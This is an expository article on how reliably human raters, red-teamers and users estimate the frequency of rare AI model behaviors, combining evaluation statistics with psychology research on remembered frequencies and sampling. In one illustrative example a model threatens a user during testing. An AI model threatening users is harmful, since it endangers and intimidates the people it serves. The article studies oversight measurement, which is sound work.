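# How reliably human raters judge the frequency of rare model behaviors

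## Rates, denominators and the tasks given to raters

A rater is any person who labels, scores, compares or monitors what an AI model produces. Raters often have to judge how frequently a model does something it should not, such as inventing a fact or giving dangerous instructions. Some count, but many estimate from a batch of outputs they have just read or from months of ordinary use. The judgment is hardest when the behavior is rare, because most people who look for it will see it once or never. Much of what is known about raters of AI outputs comes from other fields, including decades of psychological research on how people judge frequencies, and radiology and baggage screening, where people search for rare things every working day.

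How often a language model invents a source depends on the model and on whether the user asks for references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models of the previous generation for scholarly references in four fields and checked the resulting 69,557 citations against three bibliographic databases. The share that failed the check ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser then gave the same models the same topics without requesting references, and the 3,030 responses contained no formal citations, so none were invented. A student who asks for a bibliography may therefore encounter a very different rate from an office worker who asks the same model for an explanation.

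The failure rate also depends on which citation requests are sampled. Across all ten models, it was 26.6% for questions about language processing and AI and 50.1% for questions about structural engineering.

The rate of invented citations also depends on what counts as invented. Naser scored each citation from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a real publication, and accepted it as real at 80. Lowering the threshold to 65 narrows the range across models to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and reduces Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 56.8% to 22.8%. The lower threshold may be reasonable, because when Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, it found 71 of them to be genuine. Two careful researchers could disagree about whether a real paper with a garbled title is an invented source, and publish rates that differ by a factor of two. In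 *GhostCite* (2026), a separate test of 13 models, rates ranged from 14.23% to 94.93%.

### Per what?

A rate is the number of cases divided by a stated number of opportunities. Naser's opportunities were citations. Sakai and colleagues, whose audit *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes, counted published papers. They found at least one hallucinated reference in 295 of 17,842 conference papers, or 1.7%. That figure depends on how many authors used a model and how many checked its work, so comparing it with Naser's 11.4% can't show that hallucinated references are less common than Naser thought. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, objects to the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it leaves out the group and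 the period. "The model hallucinates 2% of the time" similarly leaves out which outputs were counted and over what period.

Suppose a model invents a source in 0.1% of its responses to everyday prompts. If these cases occur independently, a conversation of 20 responses has about a 2% chance of containing at least one, and a user who receives 1,000 responses in a year has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The behavior's rate therefore depends on whether the denominator is responses, conversations or users.

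Arithmetic alone cannot safely convert a rate from one denominator to another, because real cases do not occur independently. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labeled 400 real conversations from 2023, each with two responses. They defined hallucinations as output that is incorrect or that conflicts with the context or the user's request, and found them in 31.4% of responses and 40.8% of conversations. If hallucinations had occurred independently, about 53% of conversations would have contained at least one. They clustered instead, and 88 conversations had hallucinations in both responses.

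Published test results can mix rates per prompt with rates per response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites the document Anthropic released with its Claude 2 model, which reports four failures among 328 harmful prompts, about 1.2%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters to them. If each of the four prompts drew at least one bad response and the others drew none, that rate could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. The document does not report the number of bad responses, which is needed to calculate it.

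### Four different jobs

People can help establish a rate through any of four tasks, and someone who is good at one may be poor at another.

The most basic task is classifying, in which a rater looks at one output and decides whether it shows the behavior. Paid annotators do this, as do monitors, who watch a system at work and step in when it misbehaves. Users sometimes do it too. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), participants went back over their own chats and flagged hallucinations turn by turn. In classifying tasks, the researcher calculates the rate afterwards by dividing flags by items, so raters never have to estimate it. The result depends on the labels, which are less reliable than one might hope. In the study by Ren and colleagues, three annotators with degrees in computing fields and training for the task had an agreement of 0.591 on what counted as a hallucination,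 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People also miss a larger share of real cases as those cases become rarer, which is known as the prevalence effect.

Inferring a rate means using a sample of a model's outputs to estimate how often the model shows a behavior in general. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its failures, do this whenever they use an afternoon of attempts to judge how often the model fails. A rater can label every output correctly and still estimate the rate badly because the sample was small or the prompts were unusual.

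Ordinary users mostly judge frequency from memory, because surveys reach them long after the event, with no outputs in front of them. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes sometimes, often or very often, which is a rough rate in words, without a denominator. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked the easier question of whether people had ever experienced a hallucination, and 68% said yes, 18% said no and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Users cannot later count an invented source that they took for real, and memory also biases their reports of the cases they did notice.

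Finally, a rater may choose between two outputs without being asked for a rate. Raters make such choices on public ranking sites such as Chatbot Arena, which *Moving LLM evaluation forward* (Polonioli, 2025) describes as rewarding models that do well in direct comparison. Developers use similar choices, called preference data, in training. Frequency still matters because if a fault occurs in one response per thousand, only about one comparison in 500 contains it, and it can affect the choice only if the rater notices it.

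One person can do several of these tasks in a week. For example, a red-teamer classifies each reply, infers a rate from the session, and recalls the session when writing it up days later. An error in classifying replies carries over into both the inferred rate and the later recollection.

### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose each response shows the behavior with probability p, independently of the others. One response lacks it with probability 1 − p, so n responses all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. In the running example, p is 0.001. A rater who reads 100 responses has a 90% chance of seeing no cases. The chance is 59% for 520 responses, one for each prompt in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. It drops to 37% at 1,000 responses and to 5% at about 3,000.

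The formula also shows which rates a run with no cases can exclude. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no case, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, for series of more than 30 patients. The same mathematics applies to AI outputs. Three thousand responses with no case rule out only rates above about 0.1% (Kaur gives the exact requirement as 2,995). Pooled, Naser's 3,030 responses without a citation put the rate of unrequested citations below about 0.1%, but each model contributed only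 303 of them, so the limit for any single model is nearer 1%.

Readers can easily mistake a limit of this kind for an estimate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the exact version of the interval to harmful outputs and notes that the lower bound is zero when the sample contains none. The run with no observed misbehavior is consistent with any rate of misbehavior from zero to almost one in a thousand responses.

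Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically evaluate models on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A behavior that occurs in 1 in 100,000 responses has a 97% chance of never appearing in a test of 3,000, but would appear about 10,000 times in a billion. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 responses without a single case, and someone would have to judge them all.

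All of this assumes that the responses are independent, which is usually not quite true of test sets. Prompt writers tend to reword a few templates, producing families of prompts that get similar responses. In Kaur's worked example of the standard correction, 3,000 prompts in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 1,600 independent prompts. Kaur counts a hundred probes from one expert as a single trial if the expert bases each probe on the previous reply.

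Queries also differ in how likely they are to produce the behavior. Jones and colleagues call this likelihood the query's elicitation probability and estimate it by sampling responses to the same query many times. They found that many queries had a nonzero probability below 1%, including attacks that the model refused on most attempts. A query that doesn't produce the behavior on one try may therefore produce it on a later one. If query i has probability p_i, the chance of at least one case across n queries is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), and a few queries with much higher probabilities than the rest can account for most of it.

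### Misses and false alarms

So far the rater has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that a rater reads 100,000 responses from the running example, of which 100 contain an invented source, and that this rater catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. (The percentages are illustrative.)

| | Invented source | No invented source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags it | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
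| Rater does not flag it | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The 10 real cases the rater did not flag are misses, and the 999 harmless responses the rater flagged are false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the rater flags, here 90 of 100. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that the rater does not flag, here 98,901 of 99,900, or 99%. Prevalence is the true share of cases in the stream, here 0.1%.

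This rater is good by most standards, but it flags 1.09% of responses, eleven times the true prevalence of 0.1%, and only one flag in twelve is correct. Harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the rater's small error rate on harmless responses produces far more false flags than correct ones. Formulas can correct the total if someone has measured the rater's sensitivity and specificity.

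Missed cases weaken the upper bound given by the rule of three, which says that zero cases in n responses exclude rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. If a rater overlooks half the real cases, the chance of no flags is (1 − p/2)^n, where p is the true rate, so 3,000 responses without a flag exclude only rates above about 0.2%, instead of 0.1%.

### How much direct evidence exists

A direct test would ask raters to state the rate of a rare model behavior and compare their answers with a count. Very few published studies do this, and the nearest ones each lack part of the design. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied how many errors people saw, but it measured reliance, through how much they would then bid to use the AI. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people worked with an AI assistant that classified videos of blood vessels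 as flowing or stalled, and the researchers tuned it differently for different groups. When asked afterwards which kind of vessel the assistant got wrong more often, 62% of them said the errors were equal, whichever version they had used. This suggests that users judge even relative frequency poorly, but participants did not have to give a number.

In *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap*, Chen and Kristensson (2026) asked 24 participants to edit three virtual-reality scenes by speaking to a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and to estimate after each scene how many errors they had met. The researchers reviewed all 1,612 exchanges and found errors in 437, or 27.1%. The median estimate was 2 errors in the office, where the median true count was 6; 4 in the city, where it was 10.5; and 0 in the loft, the easiest scene, where it was 1. Participants who met more errors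 tended to give higher estimates in the loft (a correlation of 0.71), but not reliably in the other two scenes. Participants also reported errors that had not happened. Eleven of the 24 said the system had left objects out of the city, when it had made them and often put them in the wrong place.

Participants undercounted errors by a large margin, even within minutes of seeing them. Some of the undercounting may come from the method, since the questionnaire had no category for three of the nine error types, and participants may have counted a repeated error once. A more serious limitation is that these errors were common. Even in the loft, they occurred in 11% of exchanges, about a hundred times the 0.1% rate in the running example. At that lower rate, the same 1,612 exchanges would have contained one or two errors among all 24 people, and the correct answer for nearly everyone would have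 been zero. To test recall of a behavior that rare, researchers would have to follow each user through thousands of responses or insert the cases themselves.

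## Estimating frequency from memory

Researchers need the true count to measure how well people remember a rate, and they rarely have one for people's use of AI. Governments do record deaths by cause, so much of what psychologists know about remembered frequencies comes from asking participants how many people in their country die of botulism or diabetes each year. Other questions ask how many are immigrants or own a passport. These experiments did not use AI outputs, but the participants were in much the same position as a red-teamer estimating a frequency at the end of a month. They had met some cases and heard about others, but had kept no tally.

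### How many people die of what

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to judge the frequency of 41 causes of death, from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States, to all diseases together, which killed about 1.7 million people a year. In one experiment, participants picked the likelier cause in each of 106 pairs and said how many times likelier it was. In another, 74 people recruited through an advertisement in a University of Oregon campus newspaper estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. For scale, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000.

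| Cause | True deaths per year | Average estimate, 50,000 as reference | Average estimate, 1,000 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

(The averages are geometric means, which a few enormous guesses distort less than ordinary ones.)

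The estimates rose with the true numbers, but far too slowly. People who had heard the 50,000 figure overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated the more common ones. For people who had heard the 1,000 figure, the dividing line was about 250. Lichtenstein and colleagues called this flattening the primary bias. The group that heard the larger figure also gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. A manager who mentions one failure rate before asking a rater about another may well shift the answer in the same way.

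Flattening cannot explain another error in the table. Lightning killed slightly more people than tornadoes, yet both groups estimated at least five times as many deaths from tornadoes as from lightning. Lichtenstein and colleagues called such errors about particular causes secondary bias. After allowing for flattening, they found that both groups also overestimated deaths from floods and motor vehicle accidents, and underestimated deaths from diabetes, asthma and tuberculosis. The two groups' remaining errors had a correlation of 0.91, so they were not random. The researchers suspected that news coverage contributed to these errors. In six months of the local paper, they found 9.6 times as many reports of homicide deaths as of suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death.

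Two further experiments tested whether explaining these errors to people would reduce them. In the first, 30 new participants were told that people tend to overestimate memorable and well-publicized causes, and were asked not to let this influence their answers. Of 31 pairs, this group had the highest share of correct choices on 10, a group without the warning did best on 12, and the original participants did best on 9. In the second, participants tried to improve on earlier, badly mistaken answers to 19 pairs. Those who had read an explanation of what probably caused the errors moved closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who had not. Warning red-teamers that shocking transcripts are easier to remember will probably not improve their estimates much either. However, the warnings covered only the errors about particular causes, so the results don't show whether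 people can correct the flattening once they know about it.

### What comes to mind

The best-known explanation of these errors is the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in the 1970s. People who use it judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when examples are easy to recall for some other reason, such as vividness or heavy news coverage. The errors about tornadoes fit this explanation well. The flattening of estimates fits only if people also recall about as many examples of a rare category as of a common one, which Lichtenstein and colleagues assumed based on experiments with word lists.

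Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, objected that psychologists had used the availability heuristic to explain results after the fact without testing what it predicts. The heuristic also combined two ideas, since a person might count the examples that come to mind or sense how easily they would come. They tested both versions on German students, who judged which of two causes of death, two cancers or two infections was more frequent. They predicted choices from counting by asking people how many cases they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. They predicted choices from ease by counting how often newspapers mentioned each risk and, in a second study, by timing how quickly people recognized each disease's name.

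They compared these with two mechanisms that do not rely on availability. In one, people keep a fairly accurate running record of how often things happen, but unreliable processing pulls their answers toward the average. In the other, people know only the average for a broad category, such as accidents or diseases, and apply it to every member.

Over 736 pairs, counting acquaintances predicted the share of people choosing each risk with a typical error of 19.8 percentage points. The error was 20.5 points for the blurred running record, 26.6 for ease of recall, and 29.2 for category averages. The near-tie between the first two is odd, because the running record implies that people basically know the frequencies, while counting acquaintances is a form of availability, which psychologists usually use to explain why people don't.

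But the two leading mechanisms failed on different pairs. In 199 of the 736 pairs, most participants wrongly chose the rarer risk. A running record with estimates pulled toward the average can't predict these mistakes, because it keeps the risks in the same order. The counts of acquaintances correctly predicted 162 of them, but also predicted 74 mistakes that most participants did not make. This is fairly good evidence that remembered examples contribute to people's errors.

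Estimating frequency by counting remembered examples doesn't help much when people remember none. When Hertwig and colleagues applied this mechanism to individuals, it favored one disease over the other in only 24% of pairs, mostly because people knew nobody who had had either. People judging a rare model behavior will often have the same problem. Someone who has read 100 responses has probably never seen a behavior that occurs in one response per thousand, and must rely on a general impression of the model or on other people's stories.

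These findings weaken one part of the 1978 explanation, in which Lichtenstein and colleagues assumed that the number of examples people remember barely depends on how common something is. Among Hertwig's participants, the rank correlation between the number of remembered examples and frequency was 0.77 for causes of death, 0.61 for cancers and 0.43 for infections. Memory was a reasonable guide to frequency, so the flattening probably has another cause.

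Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, examined the most famous claim from the 1978 study, that people overestimate dramatic dangers because the media do. Pachur searched 816 articles for studies that had measured both press coverage and people's estimates for the causes of death used in 1978. Besides the original, there were two, one from Germany and one from Switzerland, and Pachur had worked on both. Pachur then sorted the causes into dramatic and undramatic ones and compared each cause's true rank with its rank in media coverage and in people's estimates.

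Media coverage exaggerated the dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but people's estimates did so only in the 1978 data. Pachur measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which give how many times more likely the data are if drama has an effect than if it has none. For people's estimates, the factor was 8.2 in the 1978 data and about 0.2 in each of the newer studies, so the newer results were nearly five times more likely if drama has no effect. Together, the three studies favored no effect by about seven to one. Estimates did follow the number of deaths that people could recall in their own social circles. Pachur concludes that people largely discount what they know from the media when they judge frequency.

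The data don't fully support the paper's subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds". Ranks cannot reveal flattening, because a person could multiply every small number by a hundred and still put the causes in the right order. When Pachur added eight datasets that had measured only people's estimates, the evidence against an effect of drama became inconclusive, and one version of that analysis found a small effect in the expected direction. These results suggest that drama distorts these judgments slightly, if at all, and that the 1978 study made the effect look larger and more dependable than it is.

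Pachur's result suggests that raters may discount an alarming screenshot they saw on social media, as people apparently discount headlines. An alarming transcript from a rater's own work is more of a concern, because people do rely on first-hand examples. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that memory of deaths in one's own circle is fairly unbiased because any death is rare and dramatic enough to remember, whether the cause was a plane crash or a heart attack. But model errors are not all equally memorable, and a rater may remember a threat for months while forgetting a wrong date within hours.

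### Inflation without a vivid example

Small rates can also grow in the telling when nothing about them is memorable. One reason is that people seem to handle proportions as odds, comparing how often something happens with how often it does not, and to perceive those odds on a logarithmic scale. The log-odds of a proportion p, or logit(p), is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). An equation that *Dissecting Bayes* credits to Zhang and Maloney describes how estimates depart from the truth:

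logit(estimate) = g × logit(p) + (1 − g) × logit(p0)

Here p0 is a middle value toward which estimates move, and g is the weight a person gives to the evidence. The estimate is accurate when g is 1 and equals p0 when g is 0, regardless of the true frequency.

Suppose a behavior occurs in 0.1% of responses, g is 0.5, and p0, the middle value, is 30%. The log-odds are −6.91 for the true rate and −0.85 for p0. Halfway between them is −3.88, which converts to an estimate of about 2%, or twenty times the true rate. With the same settings, a true rate of 1% produces an estimate of 6.2%, so people overestimate rarer behaviors by a larger multiple. This effect, called log-odds compression, does not depend on the content of the behavior.

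Compression can be reasonable. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, ask the reader to imagine guessing what share of Americans are Cambodian American. Someone who has hardly met any might guess well under 1%. But personal experience is a small and unrepresentative sample, and most groups that people ask about are much larger, so adjusting the guess upward makes sense. The adjustment reduces error on average, but it makes estimates for very small groups too high. How well it works for model behaviors depends on whether p0 is close to how often they typically occur. A rater who expects failures about 1% of the time, instead of 30%, would estimate the same 0.1% as 0.3%.

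Landy and colleagues tested the equation on two international surveys in which nearly 50,000 people had estimated the size of groups in their own countries. In the survey that covered several kinds of group, respondents overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones on 95 of 98 items. Estimates typically differed from the true values by 17 percentage points, but by only 6 from what a perfectly informed person would say after compression. In every country in that survey, respondents overestimated the immigrant population, which is a standard example of prejudice distorting perception. Yet in most countries the estimates were lower than compression alone would predict for a group of that size, so attitudes to immigrants, if they had any effect, seem to have lowered the estimates.

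A larger analysis by the same research group, *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It used 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found the same pattern for groups that people neither fear nor campaign about, such as owners of washing machines. Compression explained the errors far better than biases toward specific groups did. However, the pattern does not hold for everyone. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion of Relative Frequency*, most of the 22 people who watched displays and reported a relative frequency overestimated small proportions, but a few underestimated them.

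Random error can also inflate estimates of small rates. In a model by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, a person estimates a proportion by recalling stored records, each marked as a case or a non-case, and misreads any record with probability d. If a proportion p of the records are cases, correctly read cases contribute p(1 − d) to the expected estimate and misread non-cases contribute (1 − p)d, for a total of (1 − 2d)p + d. If p is 0.1% and d is 1%, the expected estimate is about 1.1%. The arithmetic is nearly the same as for the rater whose 1% false-alarm rate turned 0.1% into 1.09%, except that here the errors happen in memory.

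Random error can also come from guessing. Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, discusses a YouGov poll in which Americans estimated, on average, that 21% of adults are transgender, when the true figure is under 1%. Navarro simulated a population in which half the people know the right answer and the rest pick a number between 0 and 100 at random. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the average answer would be about 25%, because guesses can't fall below zero and so nearly all the errors are overestimates. Navarro calls the model too simple to be true, and the poll supports this, since its median was 12% and the model's would be about 1%. Taking the median of several raters' estimates should therefore remove only some of the inflation.

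Hertwig and colleagues found a sign of random error in their data. People seemed to overestimate rare causes of death when the researchers used the true frequencies to predict people's estimates, but to underestimate them when the researchers used the estimates to predict the true frequencies. Random error produces both patterns, because the causes with the lowest estimates include some that people happened to guess too low. The reversal was not perfectly symmetrical, so random error may not be the whole explanation. Still, the reversal implies that when raters judge one behavior to be the rarest, its true rate may be higher than they think.

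Kardosh and Sklar (2026), replying to Guay and colleagues in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, dispute that content matters so little. In their experiments, people looked at a set of faces and then estimated the share belonging to each race. When 45% of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50%, which compression toward a middle value below 50% could not have produced. When a group made up 25% of the faces, participants overestimated it more if it was Black than if it was White. Kardosh and Sklar think minorities attract attention and so take up more room in memory, though they accept that compression contributes too. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, had disputed an earlier report of the race difference, noting that people also overestimate a minority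 of blue marbles among red ones.

The face experiments resemble a rater's work more than the surveys do, because participants had just seen the items. If Kardosh and Sklar are right, a rater could start to give an unusual output too much weight while reading it, before anyone asks for an estimate. But a share of 25% or 45% is far larger than one in a thousand, and even the surveys included few groups much smaller than 1%.

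### After a week of testing

Consider a rater who reads 2,000 responses in a week. Twenty contain a dull error, such as a wrong date, and in one the model threatens the user. By Friday the rater remembers the threat in detail, along with perhaps two of the wrong dates. The accounts above predict quite different reports. (The settings are the illustrative ones used so far.)

| | Threat | Wrong dates |
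|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.05% | 1% |
| Estimate with compression only | 1.4% | 6.2% |
| Estimate with random memory errors only | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Estimate from remembered examples only | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Estimate from remembered examples, then compression | 1.4% | 2.0% |

Compression and random error make the rater overestimate both rates, but wrong dates still seem more common than the threat. Counting remembered examples makes wrong dates seem ten times rarer than they are and doesn't change the estimate for the threat. If the rater instead goes by how easily examples come to mind, the threat may even seem more common than wrong dates. That reversal would be the clearest sign of the availability heuristic, because compression keeps behaviors in their true order.

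In the last row, the rater has forgotten 18 of the 20 wrong dates but still overestimates their rate, at 2% against a true 1%, because compression more than makes up for the forgetting. That estimate looks only slightly pessimistic, and the problem shows only in comparison with threats. Wrong dates were twenty times as common as threats, but the report makes them look less than one and a half times as common. A team that used the report to decide what to fix first would give threats too much weight relative to wrong dates, at least as far as frequency is concerned.

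A researcher could separate the accounts by planting an alarming behavior and a dull one at each of several known rates in a stream of outputs, then asking raters a week later to estimate how often each occurred. If raters compress frequencies, their estimates plotted against the true rates, both in log-odds, will form a straight line with a slope, g, below 1. If availability affects raters, their estimates will differ between alarming and dull behaviors that were equally common. Landy and colleagues study prejudice in the same way, fitting the general curve first and looking for bias only in what the curve does not explain.

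Random misreading of memory differs from compression for the rarest behaviors because it sets a floor at d. If d is 1%, behaviors with true rates of 0.1% and 0.01% both receive estimates of about 1%, whereas compression gives estimates of 2% and 0.65%. With random misreading, raters should also report a small rate for a behavior that never occurred. The 1978 participants did something similar when they estimated smallpox deaths at 88 or 37 a year, although they may not have known that the disease had stopped killing Americans.

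Raters can also underestimate frequency. Chen and Kristensson's participants undercounted the system's errors. They may never have noticed many of the errors, so they couldn't have remembered them. They also gave counts rather than percentages, and a count has no natural middle value for estimates to move toward. People also tend to give rare events too little weight when they make choices from experience.

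Lichtenstein and colleagues thought that a statistical correction might be the best remedy for the flattening. If a rater's g and p0 are known, the compression equation can be solved for the true rate that corresponds to the rater's estimate. But this magnifies any inconsistency in the estimates. With g at 0.5 and p0 at 30%, a stated 2% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.1% and a stated 4% to about 0.4%, so a rater who says 4% on Monday and 2% on Tuesday has changed the corrected rate by a factor of four. Having raters mark each error as they read it is much easier.

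## Inferring a rate from a few outputs

A rater who marks every output in a batch correctly still has to infer from that batch how often the model misbehaves. If the behavior is rare and the batch is small, most raters will underestimate the rate.

Suppose a behavior occurs in 1% of outputs, 1,000 testers each read 50 outputs, and each takes the share of cases in the batch as the rate. (The numbers of testers are rounded.)

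| Cases in the batch | Testers | Inferred rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 605 | 0% |
| 1 | 306 | 2% |
| 2 | 76 | 4% |
| 3 or more | 14 | 6% or more |

No tester estimates the rate correctly at 1%, because that would require finding half a case in a batch of 50. The average estimate is still 1%, because the overestimates from 40% of testers offset the estimates of zero from the other 60%.

People seem to judge rates in roughly this way. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews experiments in which people sampled the outcomes of gambles, and reports that participants' estimates of how often rare outcomes occurred were close to the frequencies they had seen, or a little too high. Log-odds compression may explain some of the overestimation, but a tester must suspect that a behavior exists before giving it a rate above zero.

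Reading more outputs helps, but the expected number of cases matters more than the number of outputs. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. For the number of cases in n outputs, it is (1 − 2p)/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the true rate. When p is small, this is close to 1/√(np), and np is the expected number of cases. At a rate of 1%, the skewness is 1.4 for 50 outputs and 0.3 for 1,000. With 1,000 outputs, 46% of testers would infer a rate that is too low and 42% a rate that is too high. At a rate of 0.1%, 1,000 outputs contain only one case on average, so the skewness is still about 1. Most batches contain no case if they have fewer than 69 outputs at a 1% rate, or fewer than 693 at a 0.1% rate.

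### What the team hears

A team that relies on its typical tester will probably conclude that the behavior does not occur. Taking the median of several testers' estimates guards against wild guesses but makes this error more likely. With three testers and a true rate of 1%, the median is zero 66% of the time. With 101 testers, it is zero about 98% of the time, even though they would have found about 50 cases between them, because a larger team is more likely to have a majority who saw nothing.

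The team makes the opposite error and overestimates the rate if it hears only from testers who found a case, as it might in a chat channel for posting failures. If the true rate is 1%, these testers infer 2.5% on average. If the true rate is 0.1%, only 5% of testers find a case, but they infer 2.05% on average, about twenty times the true rate. Anyone who finds a case in 50 outputs must infer at least 2%, so the team can barely tell from these reports whether a behavior occurs at one rate or at a tenth of it.

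Testers who stop at their first case create a similar problem. If the true rate is 1% and each tester reports one case divided by the number of outputs read, the average estimate is 4.7%, because those who find a case early report very high rates.

The team can avoid the first two errors by dividing the total number of cases by the total number of outputs read. This works only if testers who found nothing also report how many outputs they read. Finding no cases in a batch of 50 rules out only rates above about 6%, but finding none in twenty such batches rules out rates above about 0.3%, if the outputs are independent.

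### Described and experienced risks

Testers also act on what they have seen, such as when they decide whether to keep looking. The main experiments on how people act on small samples used gambles, not AI outputs. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two gambles (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, 2004). Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each click drew a random outcome from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six choices, so each percentage below comes from 25 people.

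| Choice (the first option is worth more on average) | Rare event | Chose first option after reading the odds | Chose first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or winning 3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4, or 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| Losing 3 for certain, or 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
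| Losing 3 for certain, or 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or winning 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, or 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every problem but the second. The third problem is the most like a tester's decision whether to check, since the choice is between a small certain loss and a small chance of a much larger one. Most people who had read the odds accepted the small loss, while most who had sampled took the risk.

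People tend to overweight a rare event when they read its probability, choosing as if it were more likely than it is, and to underweight it, choosing as if it were less likely, when they learn by sampling. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. Researchers infer these weights from choices, so a person can underweight an event without holding a false belief about its frequency.

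Later studies found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 datasets with more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. The gap was 9.7 percentage points when measured by how often people favored the option that looks better if the rare event is overweighted, and 13.4 when measured by comparing choices with the predictions of prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh described risks.

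The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, and much smaller when both were risky. In the problems with a safe option, it grew as the rare event became rarer. Checking is fairly safe and not checking is risky, so the 20-point figure is probably the better guide for testers. However, researchers in this field call an event rare if its probability is 20% or less. Even the rarest event in the 2004 experiment, at 2.5%, was 25 times as common as a behavior that occurs in one response per thousand.

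### The dispute over the cause

The simplest explanation is that people sample too little to see the rare event. In the 2004 experiment, the median participant clicked only 15 times in total before choosing. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the effect with 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event. On average, they should see it twice, but 392 see it once or never, 323 more than twice, and 285 exactly twice. The imbalance was greater in their data, where 78% of participants saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. This affected their choices. In the third problem, all 12 people who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the risk, compared with 6 of the other 13.

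Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples could explain the whole gap. Suppose an event has a probability of 10%, but a person sees it in 5% of draws and treats it as if its probability were 8%. The person has overweighted the 5% they saw, but would seem to underweight the event to a researcher who compares their choice with the true 10%.

If Fox and Hadar are right, people who see accurate samples should choose the same way as people who read the odds. The gap between the two groups usually shrinks but doesn't disappear. Hertwig and Erev describe studies in which people drew 50 or 100 samples per problem and still chose differently from people who had read the odds. Wulff and colleagues looked only at trials in which people happened to see outcomes about as often as the true probabilities implied, and found a gap in five of the six problems with enough data.

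Another test gives one person a written description of exactly what someone else sampled. In one study this eliminated the gap, but in another it did so only for small samples. The small-sample results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a person who never drew the prize of 32 saw only zeros from that option. The person reading the matching description then chooses between nothing and a certain 3, and nearly everyone makes the same choice whether they sampled the options or read about them.

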